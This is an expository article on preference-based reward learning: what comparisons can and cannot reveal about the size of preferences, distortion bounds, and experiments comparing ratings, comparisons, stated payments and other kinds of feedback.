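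*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this trade-off in a task where a program learns which words are positive and which are negative. A person can label a single word, pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, or rank four words and mark where the positive ones end. The team timed how long people recruited online took to give each kind of answer, then used simulated annotators, based on human ratings, to find how many answers the program needed to reach 75 per cent accuracy. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the total time.

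| Question | Upper limit in bits | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

The limit for ranking follows from the 120 possible answers; the paper's table gives 4.3 bits, which doesn't match its formula. Ranking carries the most information per answer and needs the fewest answers, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. Simple labels need more answers and more time than either, because reading the question and responding takes several seconds even when the answer carries only one bit. When the program chose the type of question by expected bits per second, learning took less than half as long as with labels alone.

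Giving feedback takes physical effort as well as time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who taught a robot by answering preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who corrected the robot by moving it by hand. Bıyık and colleagues let the designer subtract a penalty from the expected information of each question. The robot should stop asking once the penalty exceeds the expected information for every remaining question.

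When runs are long, the teacher spends most of the time watching. The delivery robot's four runs last 55 minutes in total, and the teacher has to see them all whatever form the answer takes. Comparing A with B and C with D gives at most 2 bits, ranking all four gives up to 4.6, and grading each on a five-point scale gives up to 9.3. A few more seconds spent on a richer answer hardly matter here, but they could double the teacher's time if the clips lasted only two seconds.

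## What can orderings never reveal, however many are collected?

Among the delivery robot's four runs, A beats B by 1 unit of utility and C beats D by 20. A teacher who never makes mistakes says only which run in each pair is better, so asking again adds nothing. These answers are enough if the robot can achieve the better run in every situation. But when improving one kind of run makes another worse, the best choice depends on which difference is larger.

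Imagine that the robot can use one of two programs. On quiet days the bold program delivers on time (run A), and on busy days it knocks someone over (D). The careful program delivers late on quiet days (B) and gives up on busy ones (C). Quiet and busy days are equally common. Two teachers could have these utilities:

| | A | B | C | D | Average of bold program | Average of careful program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
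| First teacher | 3 | 2 | 0 | −20 | −8.5 | 1 |
| Second teacher | 30 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 14.5 | 1 |

Both teachers rank the runs A, B, C, D, so they give identical answers about every pair. Yet the careful program is better for the first teacher and the bold one is better for the second. A method that learns only from the answers has to choose the same program for both teachers, so it chooses the worse program for one of them. Wirth's feedback has this drawback because it is scale-free, and numbering the grades caused the same problem for the hasty and cautious policies.

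### A proof with two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar result for language models. They consider a developer who collects comparisons between answers to the same prompt and wants the best model that training can reach. Their theorem states that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always find it. The proof is short:

1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to one prompt, and the second model gives the better answer to the other.
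2. Take two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt. One cares more about the first prompt and so prefers the first model. The other cares more about the second prompt and prefers the second model.
3. The two developers would label any set of comparisons identically, so the algorithm returns the same model to both.
4. That model is the wrong one for one of them.

In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another is slightly better on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model is favoured if only wins are counted, by two to one. They also found signs of such trade-offs in practice. When they trained a model with direct preference optimisation and followed 100 test prompts, the average loss fell, but 27 per cent of them ended with a higher loss than they started with.

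The theorem shows only that an algorithm must sometimes fail. It doesn't show how much utility the failure costs.

### Queries as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, estimate what is lost using the theory of elections. They treat a language model as a set of strategies it has already learned, such as answering directly or checking every step. Further training only changes which strategy the model uses for which query. The strategies are then like candidates and the queries like voters, and the ranking of the strategies on each query is its ballot. The model can't choose a separate strategy for every query, because there are far more possible queries than it can tell apart.

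Their simplest example has three strategies and three queries that the model can't tell apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column uses the Borda count, a voting rule in which a strategy gets two points for each query where it ranks first, one where it ranks second and none where it ranks last. The quick strategy wins, although the careful one has the highest total utility. The careful strategy is never the best for any query, and the points don't reflect how close it comes.

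Standard reward models follow the same rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof. If a developer has unlimited comparisons and can give every answer its own reward, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts each answer's average win rate exactly. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must rank the answers by win rate, which is the Borda order. In the example, the fitted rewards would be about 0.47 for the quick strategy, 0 for the careful one and −0.47 for the specialised one.

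Like the scores of Zap and colleagues' ordinal agent, the Borda order depends on which other options are available. If we add two near copies of the careful strategy to the example, each always ranked just below the original, the careful strategy scores 9 and the quick one 8, so the winner changes even though nobody's utilities have. Halpern and colleagues point out that this can easily happen in practice because language models produce many rewordings of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer has to define how close two answers are.

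### How much utility can be lost?

Voting researchers measure such losses with *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method reaches. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example, it is 2.7/2, or 1.35.

Zhao and colleagues prove that for every pretrained model and every method of learning from comparisons, there is some goal for which the distortion is at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if the comparisons are unlimited, free of mistakes and collected during training.

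A simplified case with 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of queries shows where the square root comes from. Each group has a different favourite strategy. In one group, the favourite is worth 1 and every other strategy is worth 0. In the other nine, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with the favourite worth slightly more than the rest. Comparisons reveal the ten favourites but not which group is the one where the choice of strategy matters a lot.

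If the model must use one strategy throughout, the right favourite averages about 0.109 and any other about 0.009. Choosing one of the ten favourites at random averages 0.019, so the distortion is about 5.7. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the distortion rises to about 51. The full proof shows that a model that can distinguish some queries still faces such cases, as long as the possible queries greatly outnumber its strategies.

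The bound describes the worst goal for each model, and a real goal may be much more favorable. Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem does occur, using reasoning as their example. Models trained on problems with checkable answers often backtrack, returning to an earlier step to reconsider it. Most backtracking turns out to be unnecessary, but a model can't easily predict when it will be needed, so frequent backtracking can be a good general policy. Like the careful strategy, it often loses to a more direct answer on a single question.

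The team chose 50 questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, choose the better answer, as a human annotator would. It chose the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases, with both standard and minimal labelling instructions.

This shows that a judge can mark down a useful habit. But the judge wasn't a person, and both answers were always correct, so the test left out questions where backtracking would have won by avoiding a mistake. The team also didn't train a model on these judgements to see whether its reasoning got worse.

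Zhao and colleagues suggest a partial fix in which annotators call two answers tied unless one is significantly better. In the three-query example, gaps of 0.1 then become ties, so the careful strategy never loses a comparison. With half a point for each tie, it scores 4.5 and the quick strategy scores 3. The fix works there because every gap is either very small or very large. Like the graded comparisons described earlier, a tie threshold adds some information about the size of the gaps.

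### Do mistakes reveal the missing sizes?

These proofs assume that the teacher never makes mistakes. As Skalse and colleagues showed, mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry model would reveal the sizes.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, build a learning method on this. The agent keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far. If those functions don't roughly agree on the reward for a new run, the teacher compares that run with a fixed reference run many times, and the agent converts the share of comparisons the new run wins into a difference in utility.

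They prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use these rewards to find a nearly optimal policy, with no more experience of the task than it would need with true rewards. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function may be, but not on how long the agent trains.

The proof requires the teacher's mistakes to follow a known curve that never becomes too flat. The curve is likely to be too flat for large gaps, such as the one between giving up and an accident, because the teacher almost never makes a mistake about them. If the agent had runs of intermediate quality, such as near misses and light bumps, it might measure such a gap in steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a nearly flat curve can make the number of questions very large, and they suspect that a better analysis would lower it.

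To show why the agent has to know the curve, they consider three outcomes. The best beats the middle one 70 per cent of the time, the middle beats the worst 80 per cent of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3 per cent of the time. Two different curves fit these figures perfectly:

| Assumed curve | Best | Middle | Worst | 61% chance of best, 39% of worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.85 | 0 | −1.39 | −0.02 |
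| A curve that flattens abruptly | 0.20 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.005 |

An agent with perfect knowledge of the win rates still couldn't determine whether to choose the middle outcome or the gamble in the last column, because the middle outcome is better under the first curve and the gamble is better under the second. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, in which case the middle outcome is better under both curves.)

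Zhao and colleagues add that knowing the curve may not be enough. In another version of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing an option is its utility divided by the sum of both utilities. An option worth 1 then beats one worth 0.5 two times in three, and an option worth 0.02 beats one worth 0.01 just as often. The win rates therefore reveal the ratio of the utilities within a query but not their size. They prove that under this model the distortion can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

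A more basic objection is that how consistently people prefer one answer to another may reflect how obvious the difference is, not how important it is. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two answers, one with an obvious spelling error and one with dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer a corrected version of either, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign the two corrections equal value. When a serious flaw is hard to notice, as in Xing's work on attention, people would choose less consistently and the model would undervalue the correction.

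Whitfill and Slocum also note that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair of answers. A reward model can pool similar pairs, but its estimates of preference strength then depend on which pairs are treated as similar.

Their statistical evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is less convincing. They asked people how much they would pay for better answers and found that the amounts didn't follow a logistic distribution. But the model describes the mistakes people make when comparing the same pair, and doesn't specify how the gaps between different pairs are distributed.

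### Comparing gambles

A teacher who makes no mistakes can also reveal sizes if some of the options are gambles. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, those choices determine a utility scale, apart from its zero point and unit.

For the robot, the teacher could choose between a certain return to the depot (C) and a gamble that gives an on-time delivery (A) with probability p and an accident (D) otherwise. The first teacher in the opening example is indifferent when

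3p − 20(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 20/23, or about 0.87. The same question about the late delivery (B) gives 22/23, or about 0.96. With D at 0 and A at 1, C therefore lies at 0.87 and B at 0.96, and without rounding the gap between C and D is exactly 20 times the gap between A and B. The second teacher, who minds accidents much less, would accept the gamble instead of giving up as soon as the chance of an on-time delivery passed 3 per cent.

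Every question here is an ordinary comparison. If each answer halves the range of possible values for p, seven answers determine p to within 1 per cent. So the limit applies to comparisons of single outcomes, not to all comparisons.

A policy is a gamble over runs, so if the teachers could compare the bold program with the careful one, a single comparison from each teacher would distinguish the teachers. Whitfill and Slocum likewise treat a language model as a set of gambles, one for each prompt, and show that consistent preferences between whole models imply a numeric reward for every answer. Their impossibility result arises because annotators compare answers rather than whole models.

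But gambles and policies are hard to compare. Whitfill and Slocum remark that a person might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots is better. Artificial gambles are quicker to describe, but the teacher has to judge probabilities. Experiments since those of the economist Maurice Allais in the 1950s have found that many people's choices between gambles fit no utility scale. Wirth's argument that comparisons demand little of the teacher assumes that the teacher is shown two finished runs, which are simpler to compare than gambles.

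### A few questions about size

A designer can instead keep the easy comparisons and add a few direct questions about value. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) worked out how many such questions an election would need. Each voter in their model has already ranked all m options, and the voting rule may then ask some voters for their values. The table shows how the best distortion they report grows with m.

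| Questions about value, per voter | Distortion grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| None | m² |
| None, but the rule may choose at random | slightly more than √m |
| One | m |
| About log m | √m |
| About log² m | nothing (it stays constant) |

The first two rows come from earlier work and assume that each voter's values add up to 1. The other rows need neither this assumption nor random choice.

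The method in the last row starts with the value the voter gives their favourite option. It then searches the ranking for the last option worth at least a certain fraction of that value, checking the middle of the remaining range each time. It repeats the search for several fractions and treats all options between two of these marks as worth the same as the lower one. With 1,000 options, each search takes about ten questions and the method needs roughly ten searches, so the voter answers about 100 questions instead of 1,000.

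The guarantee still holds, with a larger constant, if every value voters state is within a fixed factor of the truth. If each voter's values add up to 1, the rule can also work without numbers, using only answers to questions such as "Is this at least twice as good as that?"

Zhao and colleagues present this as the most promising way round their own result. But it saves less than it seems to, because each voter in their analogy is a query. For every query it samples, the method needs a full ranking of the strategies and then dozens of further questions, whereas annotators normally make one judgement between two answers to a prompt.

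*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey of this research, lists finding other useful forms of limited cardinal information as an open problem. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) suggests labelling each preference as strong or weak, because people often find this easier than giving a value and many datasets already contain such labels.

### What would you pay for the better answer?

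Whitfill and Slocum used money to measure how much better one answer is than another. Their annotators picked the better of two answers and then stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Unlike grades, sums of money have known distances between them. They can also be compared across prompts to show that one correction matters more than another.

The team collected more than 25,000 such judgements on pairs of chatbot answers. The annotators reported that adding the amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. The team then changed direct preference optimisation so that the model's implied difference in reward between the two answers had to match the stated amount w:

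Loss = (implied reward difference − w)²

They proved that maximising the fitted reward always finds the best available model, given accurate amounts for every prompt and every pair of answers.

Their first experiment tested how well learning methods choose between whole models. They took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to compare the models directly. Each method used the annotator's judgements on the separate prompts to choose a mixture of the two models. The team counted the choice as correct if the mixture gave more weight to the model the annotator preferred. In 401 cases, the method that used amounts was right 90.3 per cent of the time, and ordinary direct preference optimisation was right 83.3 per cent of the time.

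The two methods disagreed in only 48 of these cases. The method with amounts was right in 44 of them and the ordinary method in 16, as both could be right if the annotator was indifferent. The difference is statistically significant, but the team had tried several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results. The annotators also both supplied the amounts and judged the models, so they may have tried to make the two agree.

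The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the full dataset. The table gives results in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary method | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer first | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

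The chatbot trained with amounts doesn't get more pairs right overall, but it does better on important ones and worse on style, as one would expect if the amounts direct training towards the differences that matter most. But the evidence is thin. Both chatbots are close to chance on the first test, both lose almost every Arena-Hard battle, and the team gives no margins of error for these results. The two methods also use different loss functions, and no control experiment separates the effect of the loss from that of the amounts.

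The labels have weaknesses too. Only five people provided them, and they agreed with one another about 67 per cent of the time on a small shared set. The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical and real payments are usually not very different, but that research wasn't about chatbot answers. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to put the annotators on a common scale. This assumes that all five cared about their samples equally on average, although they labelled different pairs.

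In a separate simulation, a reward model supplied exact differences in place of the amounts people stated, and the trained chatbot's average reward rose 50 per cent more than with ordinary labels. This shows how much accurate amounts would help. The experiments with people suggest that stated amounts provide some of that benefit. That counts against Wirth's doubt that people can convey more than a ranking, but five annotators are too few to settle the matter.

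### When teachers disagree

With a single teacher, mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry model are enough to recover the sizes. With many teachers, they may not be. Suppose residents compare two routes for the delivery robot. Nine in ten slightly prefer the main road, by 0.4 units. The tenth uses a wheelchair, finds the robot blocking the pavement there, and prefers the back lane by 5 units. If everyone answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the main road wins

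0.9 × σ(0.4) + 0.1 × σ(−5) = 0.54

or 54 per cent of the comparisons. Yet the back lane is better on average, by 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.14 units. A town where everyone prefers the main road by 0.16 would also produce a win rate of 54 per cent. If each resident answers once and anonymously, no amount of data can tell the two towns apart.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. They let each person's utilities range from 0 to 1 and use β for how sharply the answers respond to differences in utility, so that a high β means few mistakes. If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

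(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for some population. With β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method may reach only 40 per cent of the possible average utility. The bound rises with β because more consistent answers reveal less about strength.

The standard method, which fits one reward model to everyone's answers, does worse. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β even with no limit on how far training can move the model. Developers normally keep the model close to a reference model, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

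Gölz and colleagues find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion, about β/2, in both settings. Two copies of the model compete to produce the answer that a randomly chosen person would prefer, without fitting a reward. The aim of training is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Because such a policy may mix several answers, it also handles cycles in the majority's choices, which no single reward could represent.

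In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, respond to the exponential result. They examine the standard method with a limit on the size of the learned rewards, focusing on the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model gave before training. They conclude that the method is "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### Getting more from each person

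Other recent work tries to overcome the limit with slightly richer data. Asking each resident about the two routes twice would distinguish the two towns, if people's mistakes are independent. In the divided town, 32 per cent would choose the main road both times, compared with 29 per cent in the uniform one. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs from 2026 that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person, or one choice of the best of three answers, can reveal the whole spread of preferences.

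Collecting more comparisons from each person helps only if the learning method uses the fact that the same person made them. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to the standard method and to Nash learning, however many comparisons each person gives.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long people take to answer. They use a model from psychology in which noisy evidence for one option or the other accumulates until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. A larger difference in utility makes the evidence accumulate faster, so people decide more quickly when their preferences are strong. The choices without the times follow the Bradley–Terry model.

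The team derives a weight for each response time, larger for quick answers, such that the weighted average of the choices equals the average difference in utility. In the divided town, the wheelchair users' fast votes for the back lane would outweigh the others' slower votes for the main road. The method works even if everyone is anonymous and answers only once. It estimates the threshold from the same data, but assumes that everyone has the same threshold.

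In simulations and on an existing dataset of choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, the estimates came close to those of a method that knew the threshold. Estimates from choices alone stopped improving at a fixed error. The standard datasets for training chatbots don't record response times, so nobody has yet tried the method on them. Reading two long answers also takes much longer than choosing between two payments, and people read at different speeds. An obvious spelling error leads to quick, consistent decisions, so response times don't answer the objection that a difference can be easy to see without being important.

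All of these averages assume that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. Gölz and colleagues give each person a scale from 0 to 1, Whitfill and Slocum equalise the spread of the amounts, and Echenique and colleagues assume a common threshold. A person's choices between gambles can show how strong their preferences are relative to one another, but not whether they are stronger than another person's.

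The designer also has to decide whether average utility is the right goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but multiplying people's utilities favours even outcomes and so ranks the first answer higher.

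## How do the kinds of feedback compare in experiments?

Wirth argues for comparisons partly on the grounds that people find it easier to compare two behaviours than to grade them. Crowdsourcing experiments by Shah and colleagues supported this for simple tasks such as estimating distances. Chatbot answers and robot runs are harder to judge because each can be good in some ways and bad in others, and in experiments with them, comparisons had a smaller advantage over grades or none.

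### Do ratings and comparisons of the same answers agree?

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of feedback on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared two answers to the same question and either chose the better one or called them equal. The team turned the ratings into comparisons, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied, and checked how often the two methods gave the same result. People judged 500 pairs, and the OpenAI model GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000.

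| Result of the two methods | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 41% | 42% |
| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60 per cent of the time, mostly because one method gives a tie and the other doesn't. People's ratings tied for 41 per cent of the pairs and their comparisons for 31 per cent, presumably because two answers can both deserve a 6 without being equally good. The two methods picked opposite winners much less often, but when both picked a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time.

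How bad that is depends on how well people agree when they all use the same method. The team compared a fourth annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others, and gave half a point when only one side said "equal". The fourth annotator scored 62.7 per cent. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons by the same rule gives about 63 per cent, so switching between ratings and comparisons changed the answers about as much as switching annotators did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a majority's choices vary less than one annotator's, but they suggest much of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people.

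Some of the disagreement between comparisons and ratings seems to come from the question annotators are asked. In one example, the annotators who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the answers separately gave the dense one a much lower score because they thought it didn't follow the instructions.

The study doesn't show whether people rate or compare more consistently. The fourth annotator's ratings differed from the others' average by 1.08 points, and there is no obvious way to compare that with the 62.7 per cent agreement on comparisons. But about 80 per cent of the answers received more than 4 points, so a one-point difference can change the order of many pairs.

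When a model acted as the judge, comparisons cost more than ratings. The team paid $150 for 24,600 ratings (about 0.6 cents each) and $600 for 46,500 comparisons (about 1.3 cents each). Each comparison took two queries, because the team asked the model about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its two choices differed. Five answers to one question also form ten pairs, so rating every answer costs about 3 cents, while comparing every pair costs about 13 cents.

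Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings (the ratings model) and another on its comparisons (the comparisons model). For each of 553 new instructions, the reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged that answer against one from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the two answers, Alpaca won 33.9 per cent of the time without a reward model, 39.2 per cent with the ratings model, and 45.1 per cent with the comparisons model. When people rated the answers, the ratings model raised Alpaca's win rate by 5 points and the comparisons model raised it by 4.3.

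The test therefore favoured whichever reward model had learned from the kind of judgement the test used. The rest of the evidence may similarly favour training on comparisons, because standard benchmarks such as RewardBench check whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers first.

### Rating and comparing in one sitting

Ratings and preferences agree much better when the same person gives both. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators judged each pair of chatbot answers. Each annotator first rated both answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not call the answers equal, but they could reject both as invalid.

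The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Part of this is explained by averaging several annotators. The preference was also not independent of the scores, since someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 has a reason to prefer the first.

The comparisons still added detail that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators had a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. As with the delivery robot's runs A and B, people can apparently see differences too small to show up on the scale.

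It is less clear that they see them reliably. The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The raw comparisons scored only 0.49. The team then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where even those three differed widely, which raised the score to 0.84. Dropping another 22 per cent, where the average preference was close to zero, raised it to 0.88.

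Comparisons scored higher than the helpfulness ratings, which scored 0.79. But the team had first removed the pairs that people found hardest to compare, and removing them made far more difference than the choice between ratings and comparisons.

### Is it harder to recommend an action than to judge one?

By Wirth's reasoning, giving advice should be harder than judging what the agent has done, because people have to know the right action in advance. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold et al., 2020) compared the two with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. The agent had to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Ten students could press a key to approve or disapprove of its last action, and the other ten could tell it to accelerate left or right. Both groups had half a second per step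 by default, and could do nothing or stop at any time.

The recommendations were correct about twice as often as the evaluations, so the evaluations were right only about half the time, roughly what random key presses would achieve. The students who recommended actions also helped on more than twice as many steps. As a share of the steps available, they stepped in almost twice as often, but with so few people that difference could be chance (p = 0.11). The paper reports this difference as significant because its threshold is an unusually lenient 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of its results.

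Bignold and colleagues suspect that timing explains most of the gap in accuracy. The best action for the car is to keep accelerating in the direction it is already moving, so a recommendation that arrives one step late is usually still right. But a late "wrong" applies to whatever the car did next, and an untrained car changes its action almost at random. This explanation fits the finding that recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. A longer pause between steps might therefore remove much of the recommendations' advantage.

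The experiment also removed the main difficulty of giving advice, which is working out what to advise. Every student heard a description of the best way to drive the car before starting. The experiment shows that people who know the answer can pass it on quickly and accurately, but not how well people would advise on a task they don't understand.

On average, 66 per cent of the responses from students who judged actions were positive. Earlier studies had also found more approval than disapproval. The students who recommended actions were more confident of their accuracy and felt that the agent followed their advice better. Most students in both groups were happy with the amount of time they had spent.

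People are less content when they must answer a stream of questions. The paper cites work by Cakmak and Thomaz in which some teachers said that constant questions from the learner made them "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. This is a drawback of systems that choose their own comparisons and keep asking about them, since any decline in the quality of the answers can't be seen from the number of answers.

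### What chess commentators can teach an engine

Wirth tested whether a chess program could learn from commentators, who grade moves and positions with the symbols described earlier. These experts work without time pressure, so they should be better teachers than students with half a second to respond. A chess program looks ahead at possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in material and the safety of the king. Wirth kept the features of Cuckoo, a strong open-source program, and used the commentaries to learn new weights for them.

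The data came from 86,767 annotated games in a collection of more than 5 million. Whenever a commentator gave two positions in the same game different grades, Wirth recorded a preference for the better one, which produced about 5 million comparisons. Grades for alternative moves from the same position added 190,000. Wirth never compared grades across games, because one commentator's "decisive advantage" may be another's "moderate advantage". This avoids the problem of strict and lenient teachers but discards any information about how positions in different games compare.

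Wirth first trained on the graded moves alone and had the resulting programs play against one another. They were rated between about 2,520 and 2,640 on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess. The program was rated 2,332 with random weights and 2,966 with its original hand-tuned weights. It had clearly learned something from the commentaries, but it would still have scored only about a tenth of the points against the hand-tuned version.

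The graded positions, which were far more numerous, produced stronger play. But a tenth of them worked nearly as well as all of them, so a shortage of data was not limiting the program's play.

One cause was the commentators' choice of positions. Losing a queen is nearly always fatal, but such positions are usually too obvious to need a comment. Those that get one often involve a clever sacrifice, and the player without the queen may be winning. So the program learned to give the difference in material only 13 per cent of its original weight. To correct this, Wirth took positions that commentators had called decisive, removed another piece from the losing side, and added the comparison between the two versions. The weight rose to 34 per cent of the original and the program played better. Feedback from chatbot users may have a similar gap, since most users don't comment on the answers they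 get.

Wirth identifies noise as the larger obstacle. The commentators' rankings matched those of Cuckoo's original formula in only about 61 per cent of comparisons between a slight and a moderate advantage for the same side, but in 83 per cent when one position was decisive for White and the other for Black. A logistic loss, under which mistakes are more likely between similar positions, produced much stronger play than the hinge loss, though still weaker than the original formula.

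When Wirth deleted every comparison that conflicted with the original formula, the program recovered the original weights, even from a tenth of the remaining data. Wirth concludes that the commentaries contain enough information and that noise is the problem. However, the test is somewhat circular, because Wirth used the original formula to choose which comparisons to keep. "Noise" here means disagreement with Cuckoo, and the commentators may sometimes have been right. Their judgments reflected how they expected a game to go, whereas the formula only scores the pieces on the board, and the program's search handles the rest.

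The study also didn't train a program directly on the grades, for instance with the threshold model. It therefore shows that comparisons derived from expert grades are useful, but not that they work better than the grades themselves.

### How much does an agent lose without numbers?

Experiments with simulated teachers avoid human error and can test what an agent loses when it gets comparisons instead of numeric rewards. Wirth trained agents to balance a pole, drive the underpowered car out of the valley and swing up a two-part pendulum. One agent received a numeric reward at every step. Others learned from the same number of runs but received only comparisons between whole runs.

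The agent with numeric rewards did much better at balancing the pole, and had a smaller lead on the pendulum. It was only slightly better with the car, and Wirth had to try 625 additional settings to find one that beat the comparisons. Results can therefore depend on how much a researcher tunes each method.

A third kind of agent was also told exactly how much better each run was. This helped only slightly in all three tasks. Wirth therefore thinks numeric reward probably has an advantage mainly because it arrives at every step, and less because it shows the size of the differences.

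Knowing the size of each difference mattered more when the rewards varied a lot. In one test, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid and received a penalty of about 50 points at each step. When the penalties had a standard deviation of 1, an agent trained on plain comparisons did 0.3 per cent worse than one trained on numeric rewards, and an agent trained on comparisons that included the size of each difference did 0.2 per cent worse. With a standard deviation of about 17, the shortfalls were 17.1 and 11.5 per cent. Wirth's method for dividing credit between steps assumes that the penalties are similar, which explains why even the agent with exact sizes did worse than the one trained on numeric rewards.

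### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* makes a much broader comparison, across ten tasks: controlling six simulated walking, hopping or swimming robots, moving an object with a robot arm, and driving in three traffic situations. For each task, the team trained several expert agents on the true reward. They then collected 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from different stages of the experts' training, so the data contained both poor and good behaviour. A program turned the segments into six kinds of feedback.

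| Feedback | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | It divided the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and gave each segment a mark from 1 to 10. |
| Comparison | It preferred the segment with the higher total reward and left out pairs that were almost equal. |
| Demonstration | It let the experts start from the same point as a segment and kept the best run. |
| Correction | It preferred the expert's run to the original segment, provided that it earned more. |
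| Description | It grouped similar situations and actions into 10,000 clusters and gave the average reward of each. |
| Descriptive preference | It preferred the cluster with the higher average reward. |

The last two kinds stand in for general remarks such as "driving fast near pedestrians is bad", which apply to many moments rather than to one run. For each kind of feedback, the team trained a reward model and then a new agent that learned only from the predicted rewards. They repeated this with five datasets per task.

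Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually produced the best agents, but demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. Across the tasks, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons of segments, so the team questioned the "presumed superiority" of comparisons. In three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, including the swimming robot and a four-legged robot, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

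The team then added errors by randomly changing the rewards from which the program derived its ratings, comparisons and descriptions. For demonstrations, they altered the recorded states and actions. Errors made the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons clearly less accurate, but had less effect on those trained on descriptions. The errors often harmed the agents less than the reward models. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents' performance, especially when the feedback consisted of corrections, perhaps because the errors kept the reward model from fitting tiny differences between similar runs.

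### What the simulated teachers knew

Each description in the experiment was the average true reward of a small group of situations and actions. It was in effect a numeric reward for a single step, so the agent didn't have to work out which part of a run deserved the credit. The success of descriptions fits Wirth's finding that feedback at every step helps most. But these results don't mean that a designer should collect descriptions from people. No person could state 10,000 such averages, and if someone could, there would be little reason to replace numeric reward.

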